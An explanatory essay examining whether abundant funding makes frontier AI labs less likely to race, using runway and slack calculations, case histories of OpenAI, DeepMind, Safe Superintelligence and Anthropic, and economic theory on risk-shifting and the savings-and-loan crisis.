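# Whether abundant capital makes the race between frontier AI labs safer

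## How frontier labs are funded and what survival pressure is

A frontier lab is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the most capable level. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini and belongs to the holding company Alphabet. Training and running these models takes data centres full of expensive chips, so the labs need far more money than most young companies ever have. A lab is racing when it puts speed ahead of safety because rivals might otherwise get ahead. Anthropic itself has warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026).

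Many people think easy money makes labs race. The opposing argument is that a lab with years of funding has less reason to hurry, can pay for safety work, and can keep up with its rivals without cutting corners, while a lab short of money takes bigger risks. Worries about AI spending and possible regulation pushed down AI companies' shares in the autumn of 2026, and *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and still struggled to reach it. A fall like this may ease the race if easy money drives it, but it is a safety problem if scarcity makes labs reckless.

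### Where the money comes from

The main source of funding for independent labs so far is equity, which means investors provide cash in exchange for a share of the company. In February 2026, OpenAI announced $110 billion in equity investment (*Scaling AI for everyone*, 2026), with $50 billion from Amazon, $30 billion from the chipmaker Nvidia and $30 billion from the Japanese investment group SoftBank. A lab never has to repay this money, but if it loses money every month it has to raise more, and the next investors will want to know how it is doing against its rivals.

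Labs also earn revenue, mostly from subscriptions and from businesses that pay by use. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports from the company's prospectus that business customers who pay by use brought in about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Many of these customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so a lab that holds back a model for safety reasons may lose revenue within weeks if customers are dissatisfied with the older one.

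Google's AI work is instead funded by a rich parent, Alphabet, which made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from businesses that existed long before chatbots. Even so, Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in those three months, or 121% of the cash its operations brought in, and it sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, according to Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. In mid-2025 the comparable figure for Google and its largest peers was 60%, already a record, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. So even the richest parents now raise money from the markets. If the markets refused, Alphabet could spend less and still own a search engine, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on lenders and investors continuing to fund them.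 Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* drew this contrast a year before the fall.

Suppliers also fund the labs, which is odd because the labs are their customers. Nvidia and Amazon, which both sell to OpenAI, together put up $80 billion of the $110 billion. Nvidia will also provide as much as $105 billion in backing for the first phase of an Ohio data-centre project that is to serve OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Critics call such deals circular, because much of the money goes back to the supplier as orders. Suppliers can also end up investing less than they first announced. Nvidia's $30 billion stake in OpenAI began as a letter of intent for $100 billion, according to Tech Times's *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

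The last source of funding is debt, which a lab has to repay on schedule however its models turn out. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI plans to borrow but has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes loans expensive. Often a partner borrows instead. The software company Oracle reportedly needed to borrow another $100 billion over four years for its deal to supply OpenAI with computing power, which would almost double Oracle's debt.

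### Runway, and what a delay does to it

Runway is how long a company can operate on its cash at its present rate of loss:

runway in months = cash ÷ monthly net loss

The relevant loss here is net cash outflow, because accounting losses can mislead. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's $80 billion "loss" came from revaluing notes as its shares rose, while its cash flow for the first half of 2026 was positive.

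Take an invented lab with $12 billion in cash. It earns $1 billion a month and spends $1.5 billion, so it loses $0.5 billion a month, and 12 ÷ 0.5 gives it a runway of 24 months. (The invented lab is modest. OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, as The Information reported in *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), or about $3.75 billion a month.)

Now suppose the lab is about to release a new model when its testers find something worrying and ask for three months to fix it. If nothing else changes, the lab loses 3 × $0.5 billion = $1.5 billion while it waits. It then releases the model with $10.5 billion in the bank, enough for 21 months, so the delay is expensive but hardly frightening.

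A delay shortens the runway further if customers leave. Suppose a rival releases a better model during the delay, and the lab's revenue falls by $0.3 billion a month. The monthly loss is now $0.8 billion, so the delay uses up $2.4 billion and leaves $9.6 billion. If the customers return on release day, the lab has 9.6 ÷ 0.5 = 19.2 months left. If they stay with the rival, it has 9.6 ÷ 0.8 = 12 months. In that case, a three-month delay has cut the runway from 24 months to 12, mostly because of the lost customers rather than the wait itself.

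Most labs also have compute commitments, which are contracts to pay for chips or data-centre capacity in future years, however much the lab earns. Suppose the invented lab expected revenue to grow and signed one that adds $0.5 billion a month to its costs, starting a year after the planned release. If revenue stays flat, the lab loses $6 billion in the first year, has $6 billion left, and then loses $1 billion a month. Its cash lasts 18 months instead of 24, even though the commitment doesn't change its current rate of loss.

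| What the lab does | Cash on release day | Runway from release day | Runway with the compute commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases on time | $12.0 billion | 24 months | 18 months |
| Delays three months, keeps its revenue | $10.5 billion | 21 months | 15 months |
| Delays, loses $0.3 billion a month, wins it back on release | $9.6 billion | 19.2 months | 14.1 months |
| Delays, loses $0.3 billion a month for good | $9.6 billion | 12 months | 10.8 months |

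Even in the worst of these rows, the lab has enough cash left for most of a year, which makes the argument for abundant capital intuitively appealing. If the same lab started with $3 billion instead of $12 billion, it would have six months of runway, and the delay that permanently loses customers would leave it with $0.6 billion, or about three weeks. A manager who grants the same request from the testers in that situation may be closing the company. A lab also has to seek more funding before its cash runs out. If a funding round takes six months to arrange, a lab with 12 months of runway has only six months in which to look like a good investment.

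Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, or up to $750 billion including chip leases. It must pay much of this even if its customers use little. Kahn reported that the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". OpenAI put its compute bill at around $600 billion in February 2026 and at $856 billion in a July presentation (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). OpenAI's figures are plans, which are easier to back out of than signed contracts.

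Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how a lab could go bankrupt by overestimating its growth. A lab has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead, so it has to guess its future revenue. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing tenfold annually, a pace that would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Amodei bought $1 trillion a year of computing power in expectation of that growth and revenue reached $800 billion, the company would go bankrupt. The same would happen if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or if it came a year late. Anthropic therefore buys less than its most optimistic forecast would justify, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away.

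Slack, meaning resources beyond what a lab needs to keep going, could make a lab patient, but a lab can have an enormous bank balance and little slack. If it raises $50 billion and then signs contracts it can pay for only by growing rapidly, it may be less able to withstand a three-month delay than it was before.

### Survival pressure and competitive pressure

Survival pressure is the pressure on a lab that may run out of money, or fail to raise more, if it slows down. Competitive pressure is the pressure to keep up with rivals, which a lab can face even when its survival is not in doubt. Both push labs towards early release, so they look much alike from outside, but money affects them differently.

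If a donor gave the invented lab another $36 billion with no conditions, its runway at the old rate of loss would grow from 24 months to 96, and nobody there would have to worry about next year's salaries. But the rival's model would still come out on the same day, customers would still compare the two, and researchers who want to work on the best model in the world could still leave for the lab that has it. If the managers believed that whoever builds very powerful AI first will shape what comes after, or that their rivals are careless and must not win, the gift would not change their minds, and it might help them go faster.

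Alphabet is the closest real example of an AI developer without survival pressure. It faces little risk of bankruptcy, yet it planned to spend roughly $200 billion on AI capacity in 2026 and significantly more in 2027, even though its shares fell more than 6% the day after it raised the 2026 forecast in July. *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI* (Lake, 2026) quotes Porat as saying of long-term investment, "By the time you need it, it's too late." She was talking about capacity and didn't mention skipping safety tests, so this suggests competitive pressure but doesn't prove that Alphabet is racing.

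In the independent labs the two pressures are harder to separate. Amodei told Patel that "the pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible". The interview came out at about the time Anthropic announced a $30 billion fundraise (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). Amodei has also said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines it would "lose and stop existing as a company". I think it is more useful to take this claim seriously, though he may be exaggerating, because he explained to Patel how falling behind could end a company. A lab that stops training new models falls behind and loses its customers. Without revenue it cannot raise money or sign compute deals, so it has less computing power the following year and falls further behind. Patel reckoned that a lab which stopped training would stay profitable for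 about two months.

If this is right, competitive pressure eventually becomes survival pressure, and a lab's runway determines how long that takes. A lab with four months of cash that falls behind in March may be out of business by summer, while a lab with four years of cash has time to fix its model and try again with the next one. Money removes only the part of a lab's fear of rivals that is a fear of bankruptcy. How much fear remains is probably the most important thing to find out about any particular lab, and it is hard to judge from the outside.

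### Four claims

People who think abundant capital makes the race safer tend to make four claims together. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, and each needs different evidence.

One argument that abundant capital makes the race safer is that a lab with years of cash is less desperate, so it can agree when its testers ask for three months. If survival pressure is what matters, labs with longer runways should show more restraint. Restraint here means delaying, limiting or giving up a model, a release or a customer for safety's sake, even though doing so sets the lab back. The argument fails if competitive pressure, rather than the risk of running out of money, drives the lab's decision.

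Abundant capital could also make the race safer by paying for safety work. Safety spending covers the money, staff and computing time that a lab uses to make models less likely to cause harm inside or outside the lab. More money could help in this way even if a lab never delays anything. But a lab can have plenty of cash and still be short of chips. In Amodei's account, a lab buys its computing power first, and customer demand then determines how much is left for research. If demand is higher than expected, less is left for research, and safety researchers could have to wait for computing time.

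The claim that matters most to Anthropic's supporters is that money lets a mission-driven lab stay at the frontier without cutting corners. Anthropic explains in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This is a weaker duty than putting safety first. Unlike the other claims, this one also depends on the lab's leaders choosing safety if they can afford to. Leaders who mainly want to win would use the same money to compete faster.

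The last claim is that a lab running out of money will take bad bets because its owners have little left to lose. This is a stronger claim than the reverse of the point about runway, because such a lab might instead simply hurry, or it might shrink, sell itself or give up on the frontier, and some of those outcomes would be quite safe. Economists call this kind of gambling risk-shifting, because the owners keep the gains if the bet succeeds, while others bear most of the losses if it fails. At an ordinary company those others are mostly its lenders, but at a frontier lab they could include people who never lent it anything or used its products.

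## The case that a long runway makes a lab more careful

OpenAI's founders thought from the start that an AI lab would behave better if it didn't have to worry about money. In *OpenAI Announced*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) introduced a non-profit that would work for humanity's benefit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", and argued that this freedom meant it could "better focus on a positive human impact". Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and other backers had committed $1 billion, according to Rappler. Fan (2015), in *Inside OpenAI*, wrote that the money let OpenAI place itself on "sky-high moral grounds".

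DeepMind, a London lab led by its co-founder Demis Hassabis, looked for the same freedom inside a rich company. It sold itself to Google in January 2014 for $600 million, according to 1843 magazine's *DeepMind and Google*. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that Hassabis sold because he expected funding to decide the AI race. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook offered more. But Hassabis wanted a buyer who cared about AI in particular, and over dinner Zuckerberg had seemed just as excited about virtual reality and 3D printing, according to JBizNews' *Google's Nobel Prize-Winning AI Chief*. Safety was a formal condition of the sale, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026). Google also let Hassabis stay in London and work largely on what he liked, according to Knowles (2026), in *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics*.

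Ilya Sutskever, who had signed OpenAI's 2015 post, left the company in May 2024. A month later he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. It plans to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, which is an AI far more capable than people. SSI promised in its founding statement that its business model would keep its work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", so that it could "scale in peace". Sutskever said the company would stay out of a "competitive rat race", according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. Hetzner (2024) pointed out in Fortune that it wasn't clear how the investors would earn a return. SSI also planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so the freedom it promised from customers and sales targets didn't mean it would go slowly.

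### How slack could make a lab careful

All of these founders wanted slack. Richard Cyert and James March gave the word its technical meaning in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They saw a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom has to receive enough to stay. Slack is whatever the company has beyond the payments needed to keep them all. The company can use up slack in a bad year instead of cutting something vital, and in a good year slack pays for projects that one department badly wants but management would refuse if money were tight. Safety research often looks like this kind of project, because its supporters inside a lab may struggle to name a product it will improve.

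The invented lab from the discussion of runway shows how this might work. It has $12 billion, loses $0.5 billion a month and needs six months to arrange a funding round. It should therefore never let its cash fall below six months of losses:

slack = cash − (months needed to raise money × monthly net loss)

longest affordable delay = slack ÷ monthly net loss during the delay

A lab that has $12 billion in cash, loses $0.5 billion a month, and keeps six months of losses in reserve has 12 − (6 × 0.5) = $9 billion of slack. If customers leave during a delay and the loss rises to $0.8 billion a month, the lab can wait 9 ÷ 0.8 = about 11 months before it draws on the reserve, assuming the customers return on release day. A lab with the same costs and $3 billion in cash has no slack, so it can't afford even a short delay.

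Now suppose the richer lab still has $12 billion when its compute commitment begins, and its normal loss doubles to $1 billion a month. The lab has to keep $6 billion in reserve, which leaves $6 billion of slack. A delay that drives customers away costs $1.3 billion a month, so the longest delay the lab can afford falls to between four and five months, although its bank balance is the same.

A long runway also makes it easier for a lab to refuse a customer. A government agency might offer the invented lab $50 million a month for a use that the safety team thinks is dangerous. If the lab already counts on this income, refusing raises its monthly loss to $550 million. With $12 billion, the lab then has about 22 months of runway instead of 24, which is unwelcome but survivable. With $3 billion, it has about five and a half months instead of six, which is less time than it needs to raise money.

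Research without a quick return also depends on a long runway. A project to test whether a model hides its reasoning might take two years and find nothing. Few good researchers will join it if the lab can promise salaries only until spring, and managers who need a better product by then will probably move the team's chips to other work.

Finally, a lab with slack can raise money without hype. If a lab has to close a funding round within months, it needs an impressive demonstration or a launch date, and investors will then expect it to keep its promises. A lab that can wait can look for investors who ask for less. Hassabis, for instance, could turn down the higher offer for DeepMind. SSI had no product when it announced an investment from Nvidia in July 2026. Instead, it gave the chipmaker "rare access" to its secret research, according to Nvidia (2026).

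Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave a more general reason to value slack in his 2020 essay *Studies on Slack*. He imagined a planet of eyeless animals, where an eye has three parts that are useless until an animal has all of them. Each part makes the animal need slightly more food. If competition is so intense that the least fit animals always die, those with only the first part die, and eyes never evolve. If competition is weaker, some of them survive and reproduce, and their descendants can evolve the other parts. Similarly, a safety method that needs five years of work before it helps anyone might never appear in an industry where companies are judged on each quarter's results.

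On Alexander's planet, competition is weak for everyone, but a large bank balance protects only the lab that has it. Its rivals compete as hard as before, so the money helps the lab survive falling behind for a while but doesn't keep it from falling behind.

### What happened to OpenAI and DeepMind

OpenAI operated without investors for a little more than three years. Its donors had committed $1 billion but given only about $130 million, by the company's own later count. In March 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, explaining that it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing power and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit, whose board stayed in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

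Supporters of the argument can reasonably say that OpenAI never had abundant capital, so its change of course proves little. If the donors had paid in full, it might have stayed a non-profit for longer, but it would probably have needed investors anyway. In 2019 OpenAI wanted to train models that its donors could not pay for, which is competitive pressure rather than survival pressure, since it was not about to close. The cost of competing has kept rising, and the investment OpenAI announced in February 2026 was 110 times the donors' original commitment. A sum that seems to free a lab from money worries can look small a few years later if the lab insists on staying at the frontier.

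DeepMind is a better test, because Google did fund it. Former colleagues said in a bdnews24 report (2025) that Hassabis often put loftier aims ahead of making money. JBizNews reported that he said in 2026 that his lab did not "feel any immediate pressure to make knee-jerk decisions" about earning money from AI. This is what one would expect if a long runway makes a lab more careful, at least about money.

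Google's wealth seems to have protected DeepMind from having to sell things, but it did not protect the lab from having to hurry once a rival had a popular product. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain. Hassabis moved researchers onto shared code with defined goals, and within two and a half years Google's Gemini models outranked OpenAI's on benchmarks, according to TBPN Digest. "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will," he told Fortune (*How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma*, 2026). In August 2026, Fortune's *DeepMind* page listed an article about "stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout" at the lab. It is hard to blame the missed deadlines on a shortage of money.

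### Why a safety-focused lab might need frontier-scale money

Even if staying at the frontier uses up a lab's slack, Anthropic argues that a lab that cares about safety should not avoid it. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it explained that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. For example, a model can criticise and correct its own answers only if it is good enough to notice its errors. Studying a weaker model may therefore give misleading results, and training the strongest ones costs billions of dollars.

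Anthropic also wants to influence other labs and governments. A lab with a leading model can show that a safety practice is compatible with a good product, which makes it harder for rivals to call the practice impossible. Customers may start to ask for it, and governments may write it into law. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". On this view, a careful lab that falls behind loses influence as well as income, because rivals have less reason to copy it and governments have less reason to listen to it.

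The argument is probably weakest where it moves from needing to study the strongest models to needing to build them. Labs can let outside researchers test their models, and a government could require them to. Anthropic's supporters might answer that outsiders see only what a lab chooses to show them, and often can't change how it trains the model. That is a fair point, but it supports giving outsiders better access as much as it supports having another frontier lab.

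Sutskever has questioned how much computing power research needs. He told Patel in November 2025 that researchers built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the current boom, on two chips. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. Sutskever added that the bigger labs spend much of their money running models for customers and much of their staff's time on product features, so less remains for research than their budgets suggest. Patel replied that OpenAI reportedly spent $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than the $3 billion SSI had raised in total.

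Both of them may be right, because inventing a safety method and checking it are different jobs. A small lab can try out a new idea on a few dozen chips, but it can't find out whether the method still works on the world's most capable model without access to that model. Sutskever agreed that more computing power helps a lab build the best system.

Anthropic needs compute commitments to study and sell the strongest models, but those commitments also reduce its ability to wait. More capital helps it both stay at the frontier and keep some slack only if the capital arrives faster than the commitments grow.

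### What Safe Superintelligence has done with its runway

SSI chose to keep money in reserve rather than take on large commitments. It has raised about $8 billion, employs roughly 50 people and had released no model, product or paper by 25 November 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026). The company doesn't publish its spending, so outsiders can't calculate its runway. $8 billion would cover only about nine weeks of the cash OpenAI expected to burn in 2026, but it can last much longer at a small company with no customers to serve. SSI has apparently operated for more than two years on much less.

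So far, this approach has kept Safe Superintelligence out of the market. Sutskever turned away would-be buyers, writing in the company's *Updates* (2025) that it had the computing power, the team and a plan. Forecasters at FutureSearch reason in *Will Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) publicly release or announce any AI model* (2026) that a long runway lets the company stay silent and ignore what its competitors release.

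It is much harder to tell whether SSI is being careful. Nobody outside the company knows whether it is holding back a dangerous system or its ideas haven't worked yet. SSI has also published no safety research, so other labs have learned nothing useful from it. That makes it a weaker example for the industry, even if its private work turns out to be excellent.

Sutskever has also become less sure of the plan. When Patel asked if SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he answered "Maybe". He still liked being out of the "rat race", because companies in the market have to make difficult trade-offs. But he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, since people find it hard to imagine a powerful system until they have seen one. Patel also suggested that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.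 If AI is similar, a lab that can afford to go years without releasing anything gives up a source of information about what goes wrong.

The pressure on SSI may also be growing. Nvidia's investment, which Bloomberg put at $5 billion, according to Verdict, came with access to new chips that should increase SSI's computing power tenfold. SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips, so the deal also helps Nvidia against a competitor, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. In August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* reported, without naming a source, that some investors were pressing Sutskever for progress toward a product. One of them, Gavin Baker, announced that a model was about to appear. None did, which suggests either that Sutskever can still refuse his investors or that Baker was wrong.

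### Whether labs waste their slack

One might object that comfortable organisations waste money. Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati tested a version of this in *Is Slack Good or Bad for Innovation?* (1996), using data on more than 250 departments in two multinational companies. They asked managers how badly their department's output would suffer if it lost a tenth of its staff's time or a tenth of its budget. A department that would hardly notice has plenty of slack. Nohria and Gulati then compared these answers with how much the department had innovated, using an equation of this kind:

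innovation = a + (b × slack) − (c × slack²)

If b and c are both positive, innovation rises with slack until slack = b/(2c), then falls. They found this inverted U, and explained that some slack lets people experiment, while too much weakens the discipline that would normally stop bad projects.

The finding supports the argument for slack only up to a point, and nobody knows where that point is for an AI lab. Nohria and Gulati measured innovation in ordinary corporate departments, not caution at a company training frontier models. If their curve applies to safety research, doubling an already generous budget could reduce the amount of useful work.

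Waste does less harm to a lab's ability to wait. A lab that spends half its money badly can still delay a release for three months, as long as the other half is in the bank. But wasteful spending tends to become permanent. Once a lab has hired hundreds of people and leased buildings for them, these costs add to its monthly loss and use up the money that could have covered a delay.

In Cyert and March's theory, slack goes to whichever members of the coalition can bargain for it, and they may take it as higher pay, bigger dividends or larger departments. A safety team gets a share only if it has some power inside the lab. Otherwise the extra money will probably go to the people who build the next model.

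### What the argument needs besides cash

Even a lab with years of funding can't wait if the people who control it refuse to. OpenAI tried to deal with this in its 2019 structure by leaving a non-profit board in charge of the company. In November 2023 that board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Investors pushed for his return, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. The dispute showed that a board with the legal power to overrule investors could find that power very hard to use, though it wasn't simply a dispute about delaying a model.

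DeepMind had less formal protection. It spent years negotiating with Google for more legal independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Hassabis's freedom therefore depended on Google's priorities, which changed after ChatGPT. By 2025, some Alphabet shareholders were impatient. Gene Munster, whose firm had sold about $14 million of the shares that year, compared the company to a talented team that never wins the championship, bdnews24 reported.

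SSI says its investors are aligned with its mission, but it hasn't published the terms that would show what they can do if they lose patience. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, they include Nvidia, which wants to sell chips, and Alphabet, which has its own frontier lab. Investors like these might tolerate a long delay, perhaps for reasons that have little to do with safety. To be sure that investors couldn't force a launch or a sale, a founder would need voting control or a contract that prevents it.

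The staff have to be willing to wait as well. Many own shares in their lab, so a delay can cost them money, and the best of them can easily find work elsewhere. Gross left SSI for Meta's superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025. A year later, when asked about a string of senior departures from Google DeepMind, Hassabis insisted that it still had "the biggest and broadest research bench" of any lab, according to Semafor's *DeepMind Chief Demis Hassabis Says Google’s Still Winning AI Talent* (2026). Cash helps a lab keep people by paying them more, but it is less useful with researchers who mainly want to work on the newest model, because they may leave for a rival that hasn't paused.

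## The case that scarcity leads to reckless gambles

The last of the four claims is that a lab short of money will take bets it would refuse if it had more. Economists have studied this behavior, called risk-shifting, since the 1970s, mostly in companies with debt.

### Why owners might prefer a bad bet

Suppose a firm has no spare cash and owes its lenders 120, due next year. It can choose one of two projects. The safe one pays 110 for certain. The gamble pays 200 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, so it is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80 on average. The safe project is better for the firm as a whole.

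The owners have limited liability, so the lenders can take the firm but not the owners' houses:

owners' payoff = cash + project payoff − debt, or 0 if that is negative

If the firm chooses the safe project, the lenders take all 110 and the owners get nothing. If it gambles and wins, the owners keep 200 − 120 = 80, so the gamble's expected payoff to them is 0.4 × 80 = 32. They therefore prefer the gamble, even though it returns 30 less on average than the safe project.

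If the firm also has 100 in spare cash, the safe project leaves the owners with 100 + 110 − 120 = 90. The gamble leaves them with 180 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, because the lenders take the 100. The owners therefore expect 0.4 × 180 = 72 from the gamble, so they choose the safe project.

| Spare cash | Project | Owners expect | Lenders expect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Safe | 0 | 110 | 110 |
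| 0 | Gamble | 32 | 48 | 80 |
| 100 | Safe | 90 | 120 | 210 |
| 100 | Gamble | 72 | 108 | 180 |

The owners switch projects when spare cash reaches 70, where both projects would give them 60. Raising the firm's cash from 60 to 80 therefore changes their decision, but raising it from 200 to 220 does not. If labs behave like this firm, extra money affects the choices of a lab near the threshold but has very little effect on one that already has plenty of cash.

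The cash also has to stay in the firm. If owners could pay themselves the 100 before gambling, they would expect 100 + 32 = 132, more than the 90 they would get from behaving well.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) made the general argument in *Theory of the Firm*. They pointed out that nobody will lend $100 million to a firm whose owner has put in $10,000, because the owner would gamble on enormous payoffs that were unlikely to come. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money when you can lose only a small stake of your own. They treated a share in an indebted firm as an option to buy the firm back from its lenders for the amount of the debt. An option is worth more when the possible outcomes vary more, because its holder gains from the good ones and can walk away from the bad ones.

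Lenders can anticipate this. Ignoring interest, they would pay 110 for the firm's promise of 120 if they trusted it to choose the safe project, but only 48 if they expected the gamble. An owner they don't trust gets 48 from the loan and an expected 32 from the gamble, for a total of 80 instead of 110, and so bears the whole loss. Owners therefore have a reason to accept loan terms that stop them from gambling later. The people an AI model might harm usually have no such contract with the lab and can't charge it more for taking risks.

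### What the threshold might be at an AI lab

The independent labs have raised most of their money by selling shares, and shareholders can't demand repayment. If a lab has no debts or other fixed bills, its shareholders bear the financial loss from a failed gamble themselves, so the textbook argument doesn't apply.

But a funding round could create a similar threshold. Suppose a lab has four months of cash, and its next investors will fund it only if its model beats the current best. If the lab tests its model carefully, the model will fall just short. If it skips the tests and spends the time on training, the model has a 40% chance of beating the current best. Since the lab fails whether it misses narrowly or badly, its shareholders prefer to skip the tests.

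The temptation is weaker if a lab that misses its target is still worth something. Suppose the rushed model would again give the shareholders an expected 32, and a richer company would pay them 40 for a lab with a sound but second-rate model and an intact team. They would do better to test the model and sell the lab. A willing buyer could therefore partly replace a cash reserve, at least if the shareholders and managers will give up their independence.

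A compute commitment is closer to the debt in the example. If Anthropic's revenue fell far short of the $475 billion or more it has promised to cloud suppliers, those suppliers would be in much the same position as the lenders. The comparison is less exact when a supplier also owns part of the lab, as Amazon and Nvidia do at OpenAI. Such a supplier's losses on its contracts would offset some of the gains on its shares, so it has less reason than an ordinary shareholder to welcome a gamble.

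More funding probably does more to discourage a lab from gambling with its lenders' money than from gambling with public safety. Suppose the gamble might also do 1,000 worth of damage to strangers, and that a court would make the lab pay. A lab with 100 in the bank has more reason to be careful than a lab with nothing, because it has more to lose, but neither can pay 1,000. The worst harms that AI safety researchers worry about are far larger than any lab's bank balance, and no amount of funding would make the owners pay for all the damage.

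### The savings-and-loan crisis

The classic case is American savings and loans, or thrifts, which took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. Many of their mortgages had fixed rates and lasted for decades. When interest rates rose sharply around 1980, thrifts had to pay depositors more than they earned on old mortgages, and many became insolvent. The government insured the deposits, so savers had little reason to withdraw their money. Regulators let many insolvent thrifts stay open, and new laws allowed them to make riskier loans.

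The economist Edward Kane called these institutions zombies. In *The S&L Insurance Mess* (1989), he argued that the insurance encouraged them to take big risks, because the owners would keep any winnings while the insurance fund covered the losses. This is the same problem as in the worked example, with the government in the lenders' place. *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis* (Curry and Shibut, 2000) puts the total loss at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid about $124 billion.

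Economists often call this behaviour "gambling on resurrection". In *Looting*, Akerlof and Romer (1993) thought it explained too little of what the thrifts did. Someone who hopes that a risky loan will pay off still wants to know who is borrowing the money. Yet many thrifts kept poor records, didn't check what borrowers told them, and sometimes didn't ask for an application.

Akerlof and Romer argued that many owners were looting their thrifts rather than trying to save them. Owners do better by looting a thrift and letting it fail than by running it well if they can take out more than its true value. For example, if a thrift is worth $10 million and weak accounting rules let its owner take out $15 million, the owner gains $5 million by looting it, even if this costs the government $100 million.

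One way to take money out of a thrift was to have it trade with a related company. In 1988, the Southmark Corporation traded a group of companies to a Houston thrift it owned in exchange for property. An investment bank valued the companies at $140.6 million, and regulators approved the deal. By 1990 it was clear that the companies were worth less than nothing.

Thrift owners could gamble or loot without being short of cash. An insured thrift could keep attracting deposits after it became insolvent, and in Dallas, the centre of the Texas thrifts' activity, building continued to boom even after vacancies had soared. The worst thrifts lacked owners with their own money at risk. The crisis therefore supports the claim that people with nothing to lose make reckless decisions, but gives much less support to the idea that more outside money would have made them careful. A lab with billions in the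 bank could be in a similar position if its investors did not monitor it closely and its leaders had already secured their own fortunes.

Akerlof and Romer noted that the worst abuses mostly happened at thrifts controlled by one person or a parent company, a form of ownership that regulators had prohibited until the 1980s. At thrifts with many small shareholders, the managers wanted to keep their jobs and reputations, so they mostly chose not to loot.

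### Targets, survival and rigidity

People may also take bad risks when they have no limited liability to exploit. In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between hypothetical bets. Most people (80%) chose a certain gain of 3,000 over an 80% chance of gaining 4,000. But 92% chose an 80% chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble would cost them 3,200 on average. Kahneman and Tversky explained that people judge an outcome against a reference point and will take risks to avoid ending up below it.

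A lab's managers might see a safety delay as a certain loss of customers and cash, and an early release as something that might turn out fine. If they compare themselves with the rival that is ahead, they may feel they are losing even when they have enough cash to last for years. More money then helps only if it changes what they compare themselves with.

James March, who had helped develop the theory of slack, studied business risk-taking with Zur Shapira. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), they reported that managers expected a company to make riskier choices when it was missing its targets than when it was meeting them. Their 1992 paper *Variable Risk Preferences and the Focus of Attention* added a survival point, where resources run out. In their model, managers who are below target and focused on the target take larger risks the further behind they are, while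 managers focused on survival become more careful as they get closer to running out of resources.

Scarcity could therefore push the same lab toward a gamble or away from one. A chief executive with eight months of cash and an inferior model may gamble to catch up if they focus mostly on the rival's scores, or cancel the gamble if they focus mostly on the bank balance, because a failure would close the company. But once managers believe the company will fail unless they take a long shot, they no longer have a reason to be cautious.

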